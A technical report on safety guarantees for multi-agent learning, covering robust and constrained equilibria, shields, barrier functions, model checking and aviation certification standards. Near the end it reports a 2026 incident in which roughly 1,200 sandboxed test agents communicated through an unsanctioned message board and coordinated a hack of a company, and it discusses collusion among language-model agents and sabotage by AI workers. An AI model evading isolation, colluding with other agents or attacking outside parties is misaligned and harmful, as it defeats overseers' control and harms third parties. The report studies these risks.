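The choice of uncertainty set determines what the guarantee covers, and Shi, Gai and colleagues list formulating this set among the field's open challenges. The distance measure affects which events the set can include. A set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Farhat and colleagues also study, can't give positive probability to an event that has zero probability in the nominal model. If the simulated brakes at the junction never fail, such a set excludes brake failures, whatever its size. A total variation set includes them, but it also includes models in which the brakes fail as often as the radius allows at every stage. Those models may be far too pessimistic, but dropping rectangularity to exclude them can make even single-agent planning NP-hard.

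The formal definition lets each agent choose its own radius, but an agent's best reply depends on how cautious the others are. Suppose the officer in city A assumes that the fisher prepares for a $p$ of up to 0.054, and therefore doesn't patrol. If the fisher instead uses the nominal 0.049, the fisher fishes illegally and the officer earns 1 per round instead of 2.90. Agents trained together can adapt to each other's caution, but agents from different manufacturers would have to disclose how cautious they are or agree on a standard, and the theorems don't provide a way to do either.

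When agents plan for different worst cases, there may also be no single world in which all of those cases occur. In the coin example, each player plans for a coin that favours the other. Each player's guarantee of −0.2 is still valid, and both hold in every world that lies in both sets. However, the players' policies need not be an equilibrium in each of those worlds. At the junction with a radius of 0.1, the symmetric robust equilibrium gives each vehicle 17.0 if the nominal model is right, but a vehicle could earn 18.6 by always yielding. An agent that discovers this after deployment has a reason to abandon the policy that the designers checked.

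The theory does not determine the radius of the uncertainty set. The sample bounds count draws from the nominal simulator, and no number of those draws can show how far the simulator is from real road conditions. Estimating that distance requires real data, including data on the rare events the set is supposed to cover.

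## Constraints, shields and formal verification in the same years

Robust equilibria protect the agents' payoffs, which may be a poor measure of harm. In the junction example, robust vehicles push more often. A designer can instead treat safety as a separate requirement. Constraints limit the policies that agents may choose, shields override unsafe actions during execution, and model checkers calculate what a given system can do.

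### Constrained stochastic games

A constrained stochastic game adds costs to the payoffs. In the version that Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, study, each cost $c_j$ depends on the state and the joint action, and its expected total over $H$ stages has a limit $\alpha_j$:

$$V^{c_j}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{j,h}(s_h, a_h)\Big] \le \alpha_j .$$

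A joint policy is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. A feasible joint policy is a constrained Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while keeping the joint policy feasible.

Suppose a rule at the junction limits the probability that both vehicles push at the same stage to 0.01%, which keeps the chance of gridlock within 100 stages below 1%. If B never pushes, A may always push. If B pushes 1% of the time, A may push at most 1% of the time, and if B always pushes, A must almost always yield. A's feasible policies therefore depend on B's, and neither vehicle can check the rule from its own behaviour alone.

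The rule also creates new equilibria. If each vehicle pushes 1% of the time, each earns about 19.98 and could earn more by pushing more often, but any increase would break the rule. A vehicle that ignored the rule and always pushed would earn 27.5. The incentive to push remains, so something else must enforce the rule. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, likewise find that in one-shot games, constrained correlated equilibria can lie outside the set of ordinary correlated equilibria.

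With more agents, some may have no feasible policy left. If A and B both push all the time, a third vehicle can do nothing to bring the group back within the limit. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, point out that Debreu's existence proof of 1952 assumed that every agent always has a feasible policy. Rosen's proof of 1965 didn't need that assumption, but it required the feasible joint strategies to form a convex set. The feasible strategies at the junction don't form one. Both assignments of fixed roles obey the rule, but halfway between them each vehicle independently pushes half the time, so both push together 25% of the time, which breaks the rule.

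Jordan and Kamgarpour prove existence under weaker conditions, for one-shot games with continuous strategies. Payoffs and constraints must be concave in each player's own strategy. Wherever a constraint is exactly met, each player must also be able to loosen it by slightly changing its own strategy. A 0.01% limit on double pushes satisfies the second condition, since either vehicle can push a little less. A limit of zero violates it because, if A never pushes, the chance of a double push is zero whatever B does, so B cannot loosen the constraint.

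Even finding a feasible joint strategy is NP-hard in general, but Alatur and colleagues describe an easy case, where the game is known and has a single constraint. A planner can then treat all the agents as one and minimise the cost. Some deterministic joint policy achieves this minimum and splits into one policy per agent.

### Why a price on harm can fail

The usual method for one agent, the Lagrangian method, maximises the agent's payoff minus a multiplier $\lambda$ times the cost. It raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above its limit and lowers $\lambda$ while the cost is below it. This works because a single agent can randomise between a higher-payoff policy that breaks the limit and a safer one that doesn't. At the right $\lambda$, the two policies are equally good under this objective, and some mixture of them meets the limit exactly.

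*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied this method to teams. Alatur and colleagues show how it can go wrong, with two teammates who choose independently and share these payoffs:

| | Second agent picks 1 | Second agent picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **First agent picks 2** | 2 | 4, at a cost of 1 |

The expected cost may be at most $1/2$. Under this limit, the team does best when each agent picks 2 with probability 0.71, which earns 3.09. If a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost is subtracted from the reward, the bottom right cell is worth $4-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the team prefers that cell and incurs twice the permitted cost. When $\lambda$ is above 1, it prefers the top left cell and earns 3. When $\lambda = 1$, the two cells tie, and both are worth more than the 3.09 policy after the penalty,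 so no value of $\lambda$ leads the team to that policy.

The method calculates an optimum of 3.5, which the team could reach by tossing one shared coin to choose between the two cells. Independent agents cannot coordinate this way, which accounts for the gap of 0.41.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) keeps updating the Lagrange multiplier and proves that the resulting sequence of policies is a nonstationary Nash solution. In the example, if the team always picks the better cell given the current multiplier, the multiplier would hover around 1 and the team would alternate between the two cells about equally. The changing multiplier then replaces the shared coin. But the team meets the limit only on average over time, so a developer who stops training and deploys the latest policy may get the one that always breaks the limit.

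### Learning within a limit

Alatur and colleagues avoid prices on the joint problem. Their method is for constrained Markov potential games, in which a common function rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff, and it starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round:

1. Every agent works out its best feasible policy while the others keep theirs fixed. This is a single-agent problem, for which prices work.
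2. Only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy.
3. The process stops when no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon/2$.

Every change raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and with $n$ agents the potential can rise by at most $nH$ in total. The method therefore stops within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, or 40 rounds for two agents, ten stages and a tolerance of 1. Each intermediate policy has to be feasible, because otherwise the agents can get stuck at a policy that is neither feasible nor an equilibrium.

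If the agents have to learn the transition probabilities, the cost in data depends on how much room the limit leaves. Let $\zeta$ be the margin below the limit that any single agent can secure, whatever the others do. At the junction this is the whole limit, since either vehicle can always yield. Leaving out logarithms and a smaller term, the method needs about

$$\frac{nSH^8\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2} \ \text{ samples with a generative model}, \qquad \frac{nS^2H^{10}\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^5c^2} \ \text{ with safe exploration.}$$

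Here $c$ is a margin of at most $\zeta$ that a known policy must provide at every step of training. With two agents, 100 states, ten stages, five actions each, a tolerance of 1 and margins of 0.1, the formulas give $2\times10^{13}$ and $2\times10^{17}$. By these upper bounds, staying within the limit during training takes 10,000 times as much data.

Alatur and colleagues tested the version with known transitions on two agents crossing a four-by-four grid in six moves. The agents collide if they meet outside the start and target cells, and the limit was 0.1 expected collisions per episode. The agents never collided under the initial policy but collided in about 10% of episodes under the final one, which is the most the limit allows. When collisions were penalized instead of limited, one solution had the agents collide in every episode.

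Later work removes the turn-taking. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) shows that independent learners can reach an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. For one-shot potential games, Jordan and Kamgarpour add the logarithm of the remaining margin to each player's objective. This term falls without bound as play approaches the limit, which keeps the players away from it. The players also take smaller steps when the margin is small. Starting from a feasible point and using exact gradients, the players need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ updates. None of these results covers the junction, which is not a potential game. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives finite-time bounds for two-player zero-sum games in which each player's actions affect only its own state.

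Penalties for exceeding the limits work again when agents share randomness. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) studies correlated equilibria, in which agents see their recommendations before deciding whether to deviate. It rewrites the problem in terms of the probabilities of whole episodes, where payoffs and constrained quantities are both linear, and proves that the penalized and original problems have no duality gap. Its algorithm sets penalties, uses V-learning to find a correlated equilibrium of the penalized game, adjusts the penalties and repeats. After $T$ repetitions, the output may still exceed the limits by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so reducing the excess tenfold takes a hundred times as many repetitions.

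They also find that checking deterministic deviations is no longer enough. Suppose an agent in a one-shot game may push with probability at most 1%, and the joint policy tells it to yield. Always pushing would break the limit, but pushing 1% of the time would not, and it may give the agent a higher reward than yielding.

Constrained equilibria do not always exist. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, show that existence requires a strong condition on the available margin when agents have separate constraints, and that a much weaker one suffices when they share the same constraints. To account for model errors, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, combine cost limits with uncertain transition probabilities. Computing an exact equilibrium is intractable, so they solve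 a relaxed problem, which gives an exact equilibrium only when the relaxation is tight.

A limit on expected cost does not bound the cost of any particular episode. An average of 0.1 collisions per episode could mean one collision in every tenth episode or ten in every hundredth. The limit may also apply only to the final policy, as with Chen and colleagues' method, which can exceed its limits throughout training. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) imposes the constraint at every state, for cooperative agents in an environment without randomness. Shields are also meant to enforce constraints at every state, starting from the first stage of training.

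### How a shield works

A shield sits between the learners and the environment and replaces joint actions that could lead to harm. Alshiekh and co-authors brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. A designer builds a shield from a safety specification, such as "never collide", and an abstract model that lists the possible next states after each joint action. The model needs no payoffs or probabilities.

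The computation starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that the specification permits, and then removes those from which safety cannot be guaranteed:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some joint action has all its possible next states in } W_k \,\}.$$

The computation stops when it can remove no more states. In every remaining state, the shield allows exactly the joint actions that are certain to keep the game in the final set.

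For example, two robots that cannot reverse may meet at a narrow corridor. Once both are inside from opposite ends, they will collide whatever they do, so the first round removes that state even though they have not yet collided. The shield then stops a robot from entering while the other is inside, and lets only one enter when both try.

If the starting state is removed too, no shield exists. Suppose B's brakes can fail when it tries to yield at the junction. Then only joint actions in which A yields are sure to avoid gridlock, so the shield makes A always yield. If A's brakes can fail too, gridlock can occur even when both try to yield, and no shield can rule it out. A model that leaves out brake failures produces a shield, but its guarantee holds only while the brakes work.

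### Central and local shields

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) compares two shield designs. A centralised shield monitors all agents at once. On a ten-by-ten grid, it has to cover 10,000 joint positions for two robots and 100 million for four. A factored design uses several shields, each responsible for part of the state space and the agents currently in it. In the paper's experiments, both designs kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse, and the factored design scaled better to more agents.

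Both designs still check joint actions, so agents must communicate with a shield. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) studied how to split a central shield into one for each agent, with no communication between them. Each local shield permits a set of actions, and every combination of permitted actions must be safe.

This requirement is demanding at the junction because if both local shields permit Push, they also permit the only unsafe one of the four joint actions, in which both vehicles push. One vehicle's shield must therefore forbid it to push. Without communication, the shields have to fix in advance which vehicle may push, or alternate between the vehicles according to a shared clock. If B has no shield, A can guarantee that gridlock never happens only by yielding every time.

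### The junction with a shield

With communication, a central shield can treat the vehicles equally. Suppose that whenever both choose Push, it tosses a fair coin and lets only one of them through. A double push then pays each vehicle 3 or 1 with equal chance, 2 on average, and the state stays Clear:

| | B chooses Push | B chooses Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Push** | 2, 2 on average | 3, 1 |
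| **A chooses Yield** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Push now gives a reward exactly 1 higher than Yield whatever the other vehicle does, and no choice affects the future. Both vehicles push at every stage and receive 20 each. The threats that sustained mutual yielding no longer work, because a vehicle that always pushes is guaranteed at least 2 per stage. Learning becomes easy, but the vehicles don't learn caution, and the shield has to intervene at every stage.

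Safety now depends entirely on the shield. If the shield fails with probability $f$ at each stage, gridlock occurs after $1/f$ stages on average. In the unshielded symmetric equilibrium, both vehicles push at about 0.37% of stages, so if the shield fails more often than that, gridlock occurs sooner on average than it would without a shield.

The vehicles also have little reason to make up for an unreliable shield. If both always push, each earns

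$$\frac{2+f}{0.1+0.9f},$$

which is still 18.4 when the shield fails in 1% of stages. A vehicle that always yields to a pusher earns 10. The formula falls to 10 only at $f = 1/8$, so constant pushing remains an equilibrium until the shield fails at one stage in eight. If somebody switches the shield off after training and leaves the policies unchanged, gridlock follows at the first stage.

A designer can restore some caution by penalizing each vehicle by $x$ whenever the shield intervenes. If $x$ is greater than 1, Push is no longer the better choice against a vehicle that pushes, so the fixed roles, which require no interventions, become equilibria again. Another equilibrium is symmetric, with each vehicle pushing with probability $1/x$. In that equilibrium, a penalty of 10 means the shield acts in 1% of stages, and a shield that fails 1% of the time lets gridlock through after about 10,000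 stages on average instead of 100.

### Barrier functions for many robots

Shields of this kind need a finite list of states. For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe positions and zero at the edge of danger. The controller must keep

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

for some constant $\kappa > 0$. Then $h$ can never shrink faster than $e^{-\kappa t}$, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. At each moment, a safety filter chooses the permitted control closest to the one the learned policy proposes.

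Suppose two robots are 5 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If $h$ is the spare distance of 4 metres and $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, they may approach each other at up to $\kappa h = 2$ metres per second. They can split this limit equally, with each moving forward at 1 metre per second. If one moves forward at 3 metres per second, the other must retreat at 1 metre per second, even though it has not used its own share.

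Real robots also need room to brake. Two robots that close the gap between them at 4 metres per second, and can each brake at 2 metres per second squared, need 2 metres between them to stop without colliding. The barrier function must include that distance, so the designer has to know how the robots move.

Barrier functions are hard to write by hand for large groups of robots with complicated dynamics. In *GCBF+* (2024), Songyuan Zhang and co-authors trained neural networks to compute them. Each robot represents its neighbours and nearby obstacles as a graph, and the networks compute a barrier value and a control from that graph alone, so the same networks work for any number of robots. Training penalises the networks wherever the barrier condition fails.

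In simulations with difficult dynamics, their method outperformed the best hand-designed barrier method by up to 20% with up to 256 robots, and the best reinforcement learning method by up to 40% with 1,024 robots. A follow-up, *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025), extends the approach to robots with unknown dynamics. Its method was about as safe as the most conservative methods in the comparison and performed its tasks about as well as methods that ignored safety.

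One valid graph-based barrier function provably protects a group of any size, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to be valid, because training checks the barrier condition only at sampled positions. High safety rates are also less reassuring for large groups, because if 99% of 1,024 robots avoid collisions in a run, about ten still collide.

### Model checking

A probabilistic model checker takes a full model, including transition probabilities, and computes the answer to a precise question about it. PRISM-games 3.0, which Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Santos released in 2020, handles games in which agents act at the same time. A user can divide the agents into two groups and ask for the highest probability with which one group can guarantee an outcome against the other. The tool computes this much like Shapley's iteration, solving one matrix game per state. It can also look for an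 equilibrium between two groups that maximises their total payoff, and a later extension covers correlated equilibria.

At the junction, a model checker would find that A can avoid gridlock with certainty whatever B does. If both agents followed the symmetric equilibrium policies, it would compute the 31% chance of gridlock within 100 stages.

The answers depend on how the game is modelled. If it ends after a fixed number of stages, Push gives a higher payoff at the last stage whatever the other vehicle does, because nothing comes afterwards. Every equilibrium therefore ends in gridlock, however long the game is. A user who verified equilibria over ten stages would get a correct result, but for a different game from the one the vehicles are intended to play.

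The main practical limit is the number of states. Tools that list every state can handle up to a few million, or about three robots on a ten-by-ten grid, and adding a fourth robot multiplies the number of states by 100. The model must also be accurate. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) addresses how to learn one from data with bounded error.

### Equilibria with required payoffs

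A designer may also want to know whether a game has any safe equilibrium. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studied this kind of question for turn-based games in which each player either wins or loses. If player 0 wins exactly when the system stays safe, the question is whether player 0 wins with probability 1 in some Nash equilibrium. These games always have an equilibrium, but an earlier algorithm could return an equilibrium in which every player loses, even when the game has another in which every player wins.

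The answer depends on the policies that players may use:

| Policies | Deciding whether an equilibrium has payoffs in a required range |
|---|---|
| Stationary and deterministic | Typically NP-complete |
| Stationary, possibly random | NP-hard, typically in PSPACE |
| Finite memory | Undecidable |
| Unlimited memory | Undecidable |

Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, though they may take exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every game, however long it runs. Both undecidability results hold with and without randomisation.

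*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) gives an example that shows why searching only deterministic policies is not enough. Player 0 wins only if neither player 1 nor player 2 leaves early, and then chooses which of them receives a payoff. If the choice is predictable, the player who will get nothing leaves, but both stay if player 0 tosses a fair coin. In other games, players need memory, and the 2011 paper has one in which player 0 can be sure of winning only in equilibria that require infinite memory. A search limited to a fixed amount of memory can therefore miss a safe equilibrium.

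Stationary policies are difficult partly because equilibrium probabilities can involve square roots. At the junction, for example, each vehicle pushes with probability $(17-\sqrt{253})/18$. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the stationary problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem whose exact complexity has been open for decades.

The problem becomes decidable if the designer specifies for each player whether it must win or lose with certainty. For many common objectives, an algorithm can then solve it in polynomial time. The 2009 paper's negative results also hold for long-run average payoffs, but the paper leaves open whether they hold for discounted payoffs. A designer can still check one particular set of stationary policies.

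### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Knowledge of the environment | The other agents | Communication | Safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking in constrained potential games | Payoffs and costs; transitions can be learned | All follow the method | To take turns in training | A feasible joint policy |
| Constrained correlated equilibrium | Can be learned from play | All stay within their limits | Shared random signal | Not for training, which may exceed the limits |
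| Central shield | All possible transitions | All obey the shield | At every stage | A state in the shield's safe set |
| Local shields | All possible transitions | Each carries its own shield | None, if all see the same state | A state in the shields' safe set |
| Barrier functions | Equations of motion, or data for training | Neighbours do their share | Sensing of neighbours | A position with $h \ge 0$ |
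| Model checking | Full model with probabilities | Any behaviour, or an equilibrium, depending on the question | None | The result holds for the states checked |

Only model checking, and shields or barriers built for the worst case, can protect against agents outside the designer's control.

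## What safety-critical use requires, as of 2026

Safety regulators first decide how often a disaster may happen, then ask the manufacturer for evidence that it will not happen more often. Aviation regulators make this demand most explicitly.

### One in a billion per hour

For large aircraft, the limit is one occurrence per billion flight hours for each failure condition that could be catastrophic. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of the total:

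$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour.}$$

Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training firm, explains that the 100 is an arbitrary assumption, needed because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the overall target until engineers have analysed all its systems together. As the firm paraphrases it, the European rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

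Power grid operators follow a similar rule, N−1, which requires the grid to keep running after losing any one line or generator. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. The symmetric equilibrium at the junction would fall under ISO 21448, since both vehicles work as designed and gridlock is still certain.

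### Which learning systems the aviation texts cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but it says manufacturers should expect to define the conditions in which the system will operate, and to show that the training data represent those conditions and that the model performs adequately on data it has not seen. EASA accepts that some uncertainty about how the model works internally may remain, and asks for measures to reduce the resulting risk.

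Issue 02 excludes nearly everything this report has covered. It applies only to models that developers freeze before approval, so it leaves out learning in operation. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and "Level 3" systems, which have full authority to act. EASA will not initially accept machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

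EASA proposed its first detailed rules on AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 of the Concept Paper that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

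*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA concedes nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. It also reports that a system shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where the most catastrophic failures are possible.

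These demands do not yet cover several learners that adapt to each other. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to put to applicants. The questions cover data, human oversight, cyber threats and declining performance after deployment, but not the effect of one learning system on another. Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, excludes even the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger system from its guidance, *NI692* (2025).

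A frozen model can still become unsafe when the agents around it change. Suppose a regulator approves vehicle A, which always pushes, based on evidence that vehicle B always yields. If B's manufacturer then releases an update that makes B push occasionally, A becomes dangerous even though it hasn't changed and would still pass every test it passed before. A regulator who counted B's behaviour among A's operating conditions would have to reopen A's approval whenever B's software changed.

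### What a payoff tolerance permits

Most of the theorems bound expected payoffs, or the gain from deviating, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If payoffs are scaled so that an agent can earn at most 1 per episode, a disaster that destroys the whole amount and happens with probability $\varepsilon$ lowers the expected payoff by $\varepsilon$, which is within the tolerance. With hour-long episodes and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the guarantee permits one disaster every 100 hours, a rate ten million times the aviation limit.

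A developer could set a much smaller tolerance $\varepsilon$, but the data requirement grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. In the earlier example of ten stages, 100 states and five actions per agent, V-learning's bound for a tolerance of one billionth of the total payoff is $5\times10^{23}$ episodes, which would take about 16 billion years at a million simulated episodes per second. A method that matched the known lower bound would still need 160 million years in the worst case.

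The developer could instead put a higher price on the disaster. At the junction, let Gridlock cost each vehicle $m$ per stage for ever instead of paying 0. The condition for the symmetric equilibrium becomes

$$9q^2 - (17+9m)\,q + 1 = 0,$$

so the vehicles push less often as $m$ rises. At $m = 3{,}512$ the probability of a double push falls to one in a billion per stage.

That holds only if the vehicles reach the exact equilibrium. Total payoffs now range over roughly 35,000, so a tolerance of 1% of the range is about 350. If each vehicle pushes 3% of the time, either can gain at most 282 by deviating. This counts as an approximate equilibrium, but gridlock still occurs after about 1,100 stages on average. If the range grows by a factor of $M$, keeping the same absolute tolerance takes about $M^2$ times as many episodes.

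Testing directly for the disaster is less demanding, but still infeasible at aviation's standard. To show with 95% confidence that an event has probability below $p$ per hour, a tester needs about $3/p$ hours without the event. For $p = 10^{-9}$, that is three billion hours, or 342,000 years of continuous operation. The standard for self-driving cars is lower because they are compared with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Both figures assume that the policy and the traffic stay the same, so the count restarts whenever a learning agent updates its policy.

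Aircraft manufacturers show by analysis that a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour with probability $10^{-10}$. But if the channels are not fully independent and 1% of failures strike both at once, the joint rate is about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the limit. Copies of one learned policy are poorly suited to this method because a situation that causes one copy to fail will tend to make the others fail.

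### Joint deviations, faults and bystanders

Nash equilibrium resembles N−1 and the single-failure rule in that it considers one change at a time. But aviation also limits combinations of failures, while Nash equilibrium places no limit on agents deviating together. Suppose that any two of three agents can jointly override a safety limit and gain 1 each, while one agent acting alone achieves nothing. Never overriding is then an exact Nash equilibrium, although any two agents would gain by overriding together. A stricter notion, strong equilibrium, excludes such joint deviations, but many games have no strong equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has none because both players gain if they switch together from mutual defection to cooperation.

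Equilibrium also deters only those deviations that an agent would choose. A lower payoff does nothing to stop a vehicle with a stuck accelerator.

A game's payoffs can also leave out the interests of people it affects. If a pushing vehicle injured a pedestrian once in 10,000 stages, every payoff in the junction game would stay the same, and so would every equilibrium. A designer can add a penalty or a constraint for the injury, but only after recognizing that pedestrians are at risk.

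The finite-state proofs don't cover neural networks either. For these networks, EASA asks for evidence that performance carries over from training data to new data. Standard generalization bounds assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when other agents learn, because they change the situations the network encounters.

### Where multi-agent learning is in use or on trial

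The largest published figures for driving come from simulation. Cusumano-Towner and co-authors trained a driving policy entirely in self-play, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It averaged 17.5 years (about 150,000 hours) of continuous simulated driving between incidents. An incident can be far milder than a fatal crash, so this figure isn't directly comparable with aviation's billion hours. The figure also depends on how well the simulator represents real roads and drivers.

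The best-known field test took place in November 2022, when a research consortium put 100 cars with learned speed controllers into rush-hour traffic on a motorway near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Jang and co-authors describe the controllers in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). The team trained them in simulation with single-agent rather than multi-agent methods, and a human driver sat in every car.

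Human supervision was also the main safeguard in the air. The American defence research agency DARPA announced in 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown a modified F-16 in 21 test flights, including dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. For civil air traffic, the evidence still comes from simulation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that British researchers trained in a digital copy of London's airspace built with data from over 20 million flights.

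Researchers have mostly tested learned traffic signals in simulators too. On American streets, such a controller would be backed up by a much older safeguard, a separate device in the signal cabinet that switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects conflicting greens. A badly trained controller could cause long queues, but it could cause a crash through conflicting greens only if this device also failed.

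Research on power grids provides little evidence about systems with several learners. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019, one agent usually controls the whole simulated grid. The evidence for graph-based barrier methods for robot teams also comes mainly from simulation.

Game theory itself has a longer record of use in security. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) cites ARMOR, a system introduced at Los Angeles International Airport by 2008, which used a game between a defender and an attacker to randomise security measures. ARMOR solved its game from a model and people carried out the plan, so it needed no guarantee about learning. Its value still depended on how well the model described real attackers.

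### Groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents fit the theory less well than vehicles do. They are pre-trained, they communicate in free text, and different owners deploy them for different purposes. Schroeder de Witt argues that nobody can predict collusion or cascading failures by analysing such agents one at a time. He also argues that game theory and multi-agent learning only partly explain how pre-trained agents respond to each other and behaviour far from equilibrium.

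*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and co-authors, sorts the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two vehicles miscoordinate if both move ahead because each expects the other to yield. Collusion is harder to express in the terms used so far, because colluding agents may be in equilibrium with each other while harming someone outside the game.

In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, Schmidt Sciences puts realistic and reproducible test environments first on its list of what is missing. It also seeks a principled account of when results from these environments hold outside the simulation. Theorems on robust stochastic games leave a similar gap, since they take the distance between the simulator and the world as given. Other needs on the list are methods for predicting how a population's behaviour changes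 with its size, ways for agents to prove their identity and make binding commitments, and tools for detecting collusion. Possible controls include circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents may act.

Which equilibrium concept to use is unsettled. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this as an open problem because agents that can show each other their code may be able to make commitments that standard concepts don't allow for. The agenda also discusses Carroll's 2015 proof that, if an employer doesn't know all the actions open to a worker, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, can severely harm the employer. AISI doesn't want to assume this of AI agents.

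An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can interact when nobody intends them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes about 1,200 OpenAI test agents in separate sandboxes that communicated through an unsanctioned message board and used it to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. No theorem covered a group of agents that its designers believed to be isolated.

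### Whether missing guarantees should bar deployment

The case for a bar rests on the numbers above. Testing can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, and no theorem guarantees that rate for neural policies that interact with other learners. Average performance is also a poor guide to the worst case, as the attacks on superhuman Go programs showed. On this view, a developer who can't say how often a system will cause a disaster hasn't met the standard that aviation sets for every other critical component.

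Defenders of deployment reply that no engineered system meets such a standard through one proof. Aviation's target contains an arbitrary factor of 100. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from EASA's predecessor, the JAA, says that a single design principle is seldom adequate and that engineers usually need to combine two or more, such as high-quality parts and backup systems. Human drivers have not been proven safe either, and if a learned system causes fewer deaths than they do, banning it would mean more deaths. The "net safety benefit" in EASA's draft gives this argument some weight.

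A theorem about the learner isn't always necessary, but doing without one depends on layers of protection that work independently of each other. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board, although both carried working collision-avoidance systems. The systems had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller, who was also a layer of protection, had told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed him, so both aircraft descended.

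Safety-critical use requires different evidence for a learned traffic signal than for a learned driver. The signal's conflict detector is simple, can be tested separately, and works the same way whatever the controller has learned, so the lack of theorems about learning puts traffic flow at risk much more than lives. Two cars from different manufacturers at an unsignalled junction have no such device between them. Emergency braking helps, but it has to work at the speeds and distances that the two learned policies produce. The evidence therefore has to cover the two policies together, including after either manufacturer changes one of them, and the aviation texts don't yet describe what such evidence would look like.
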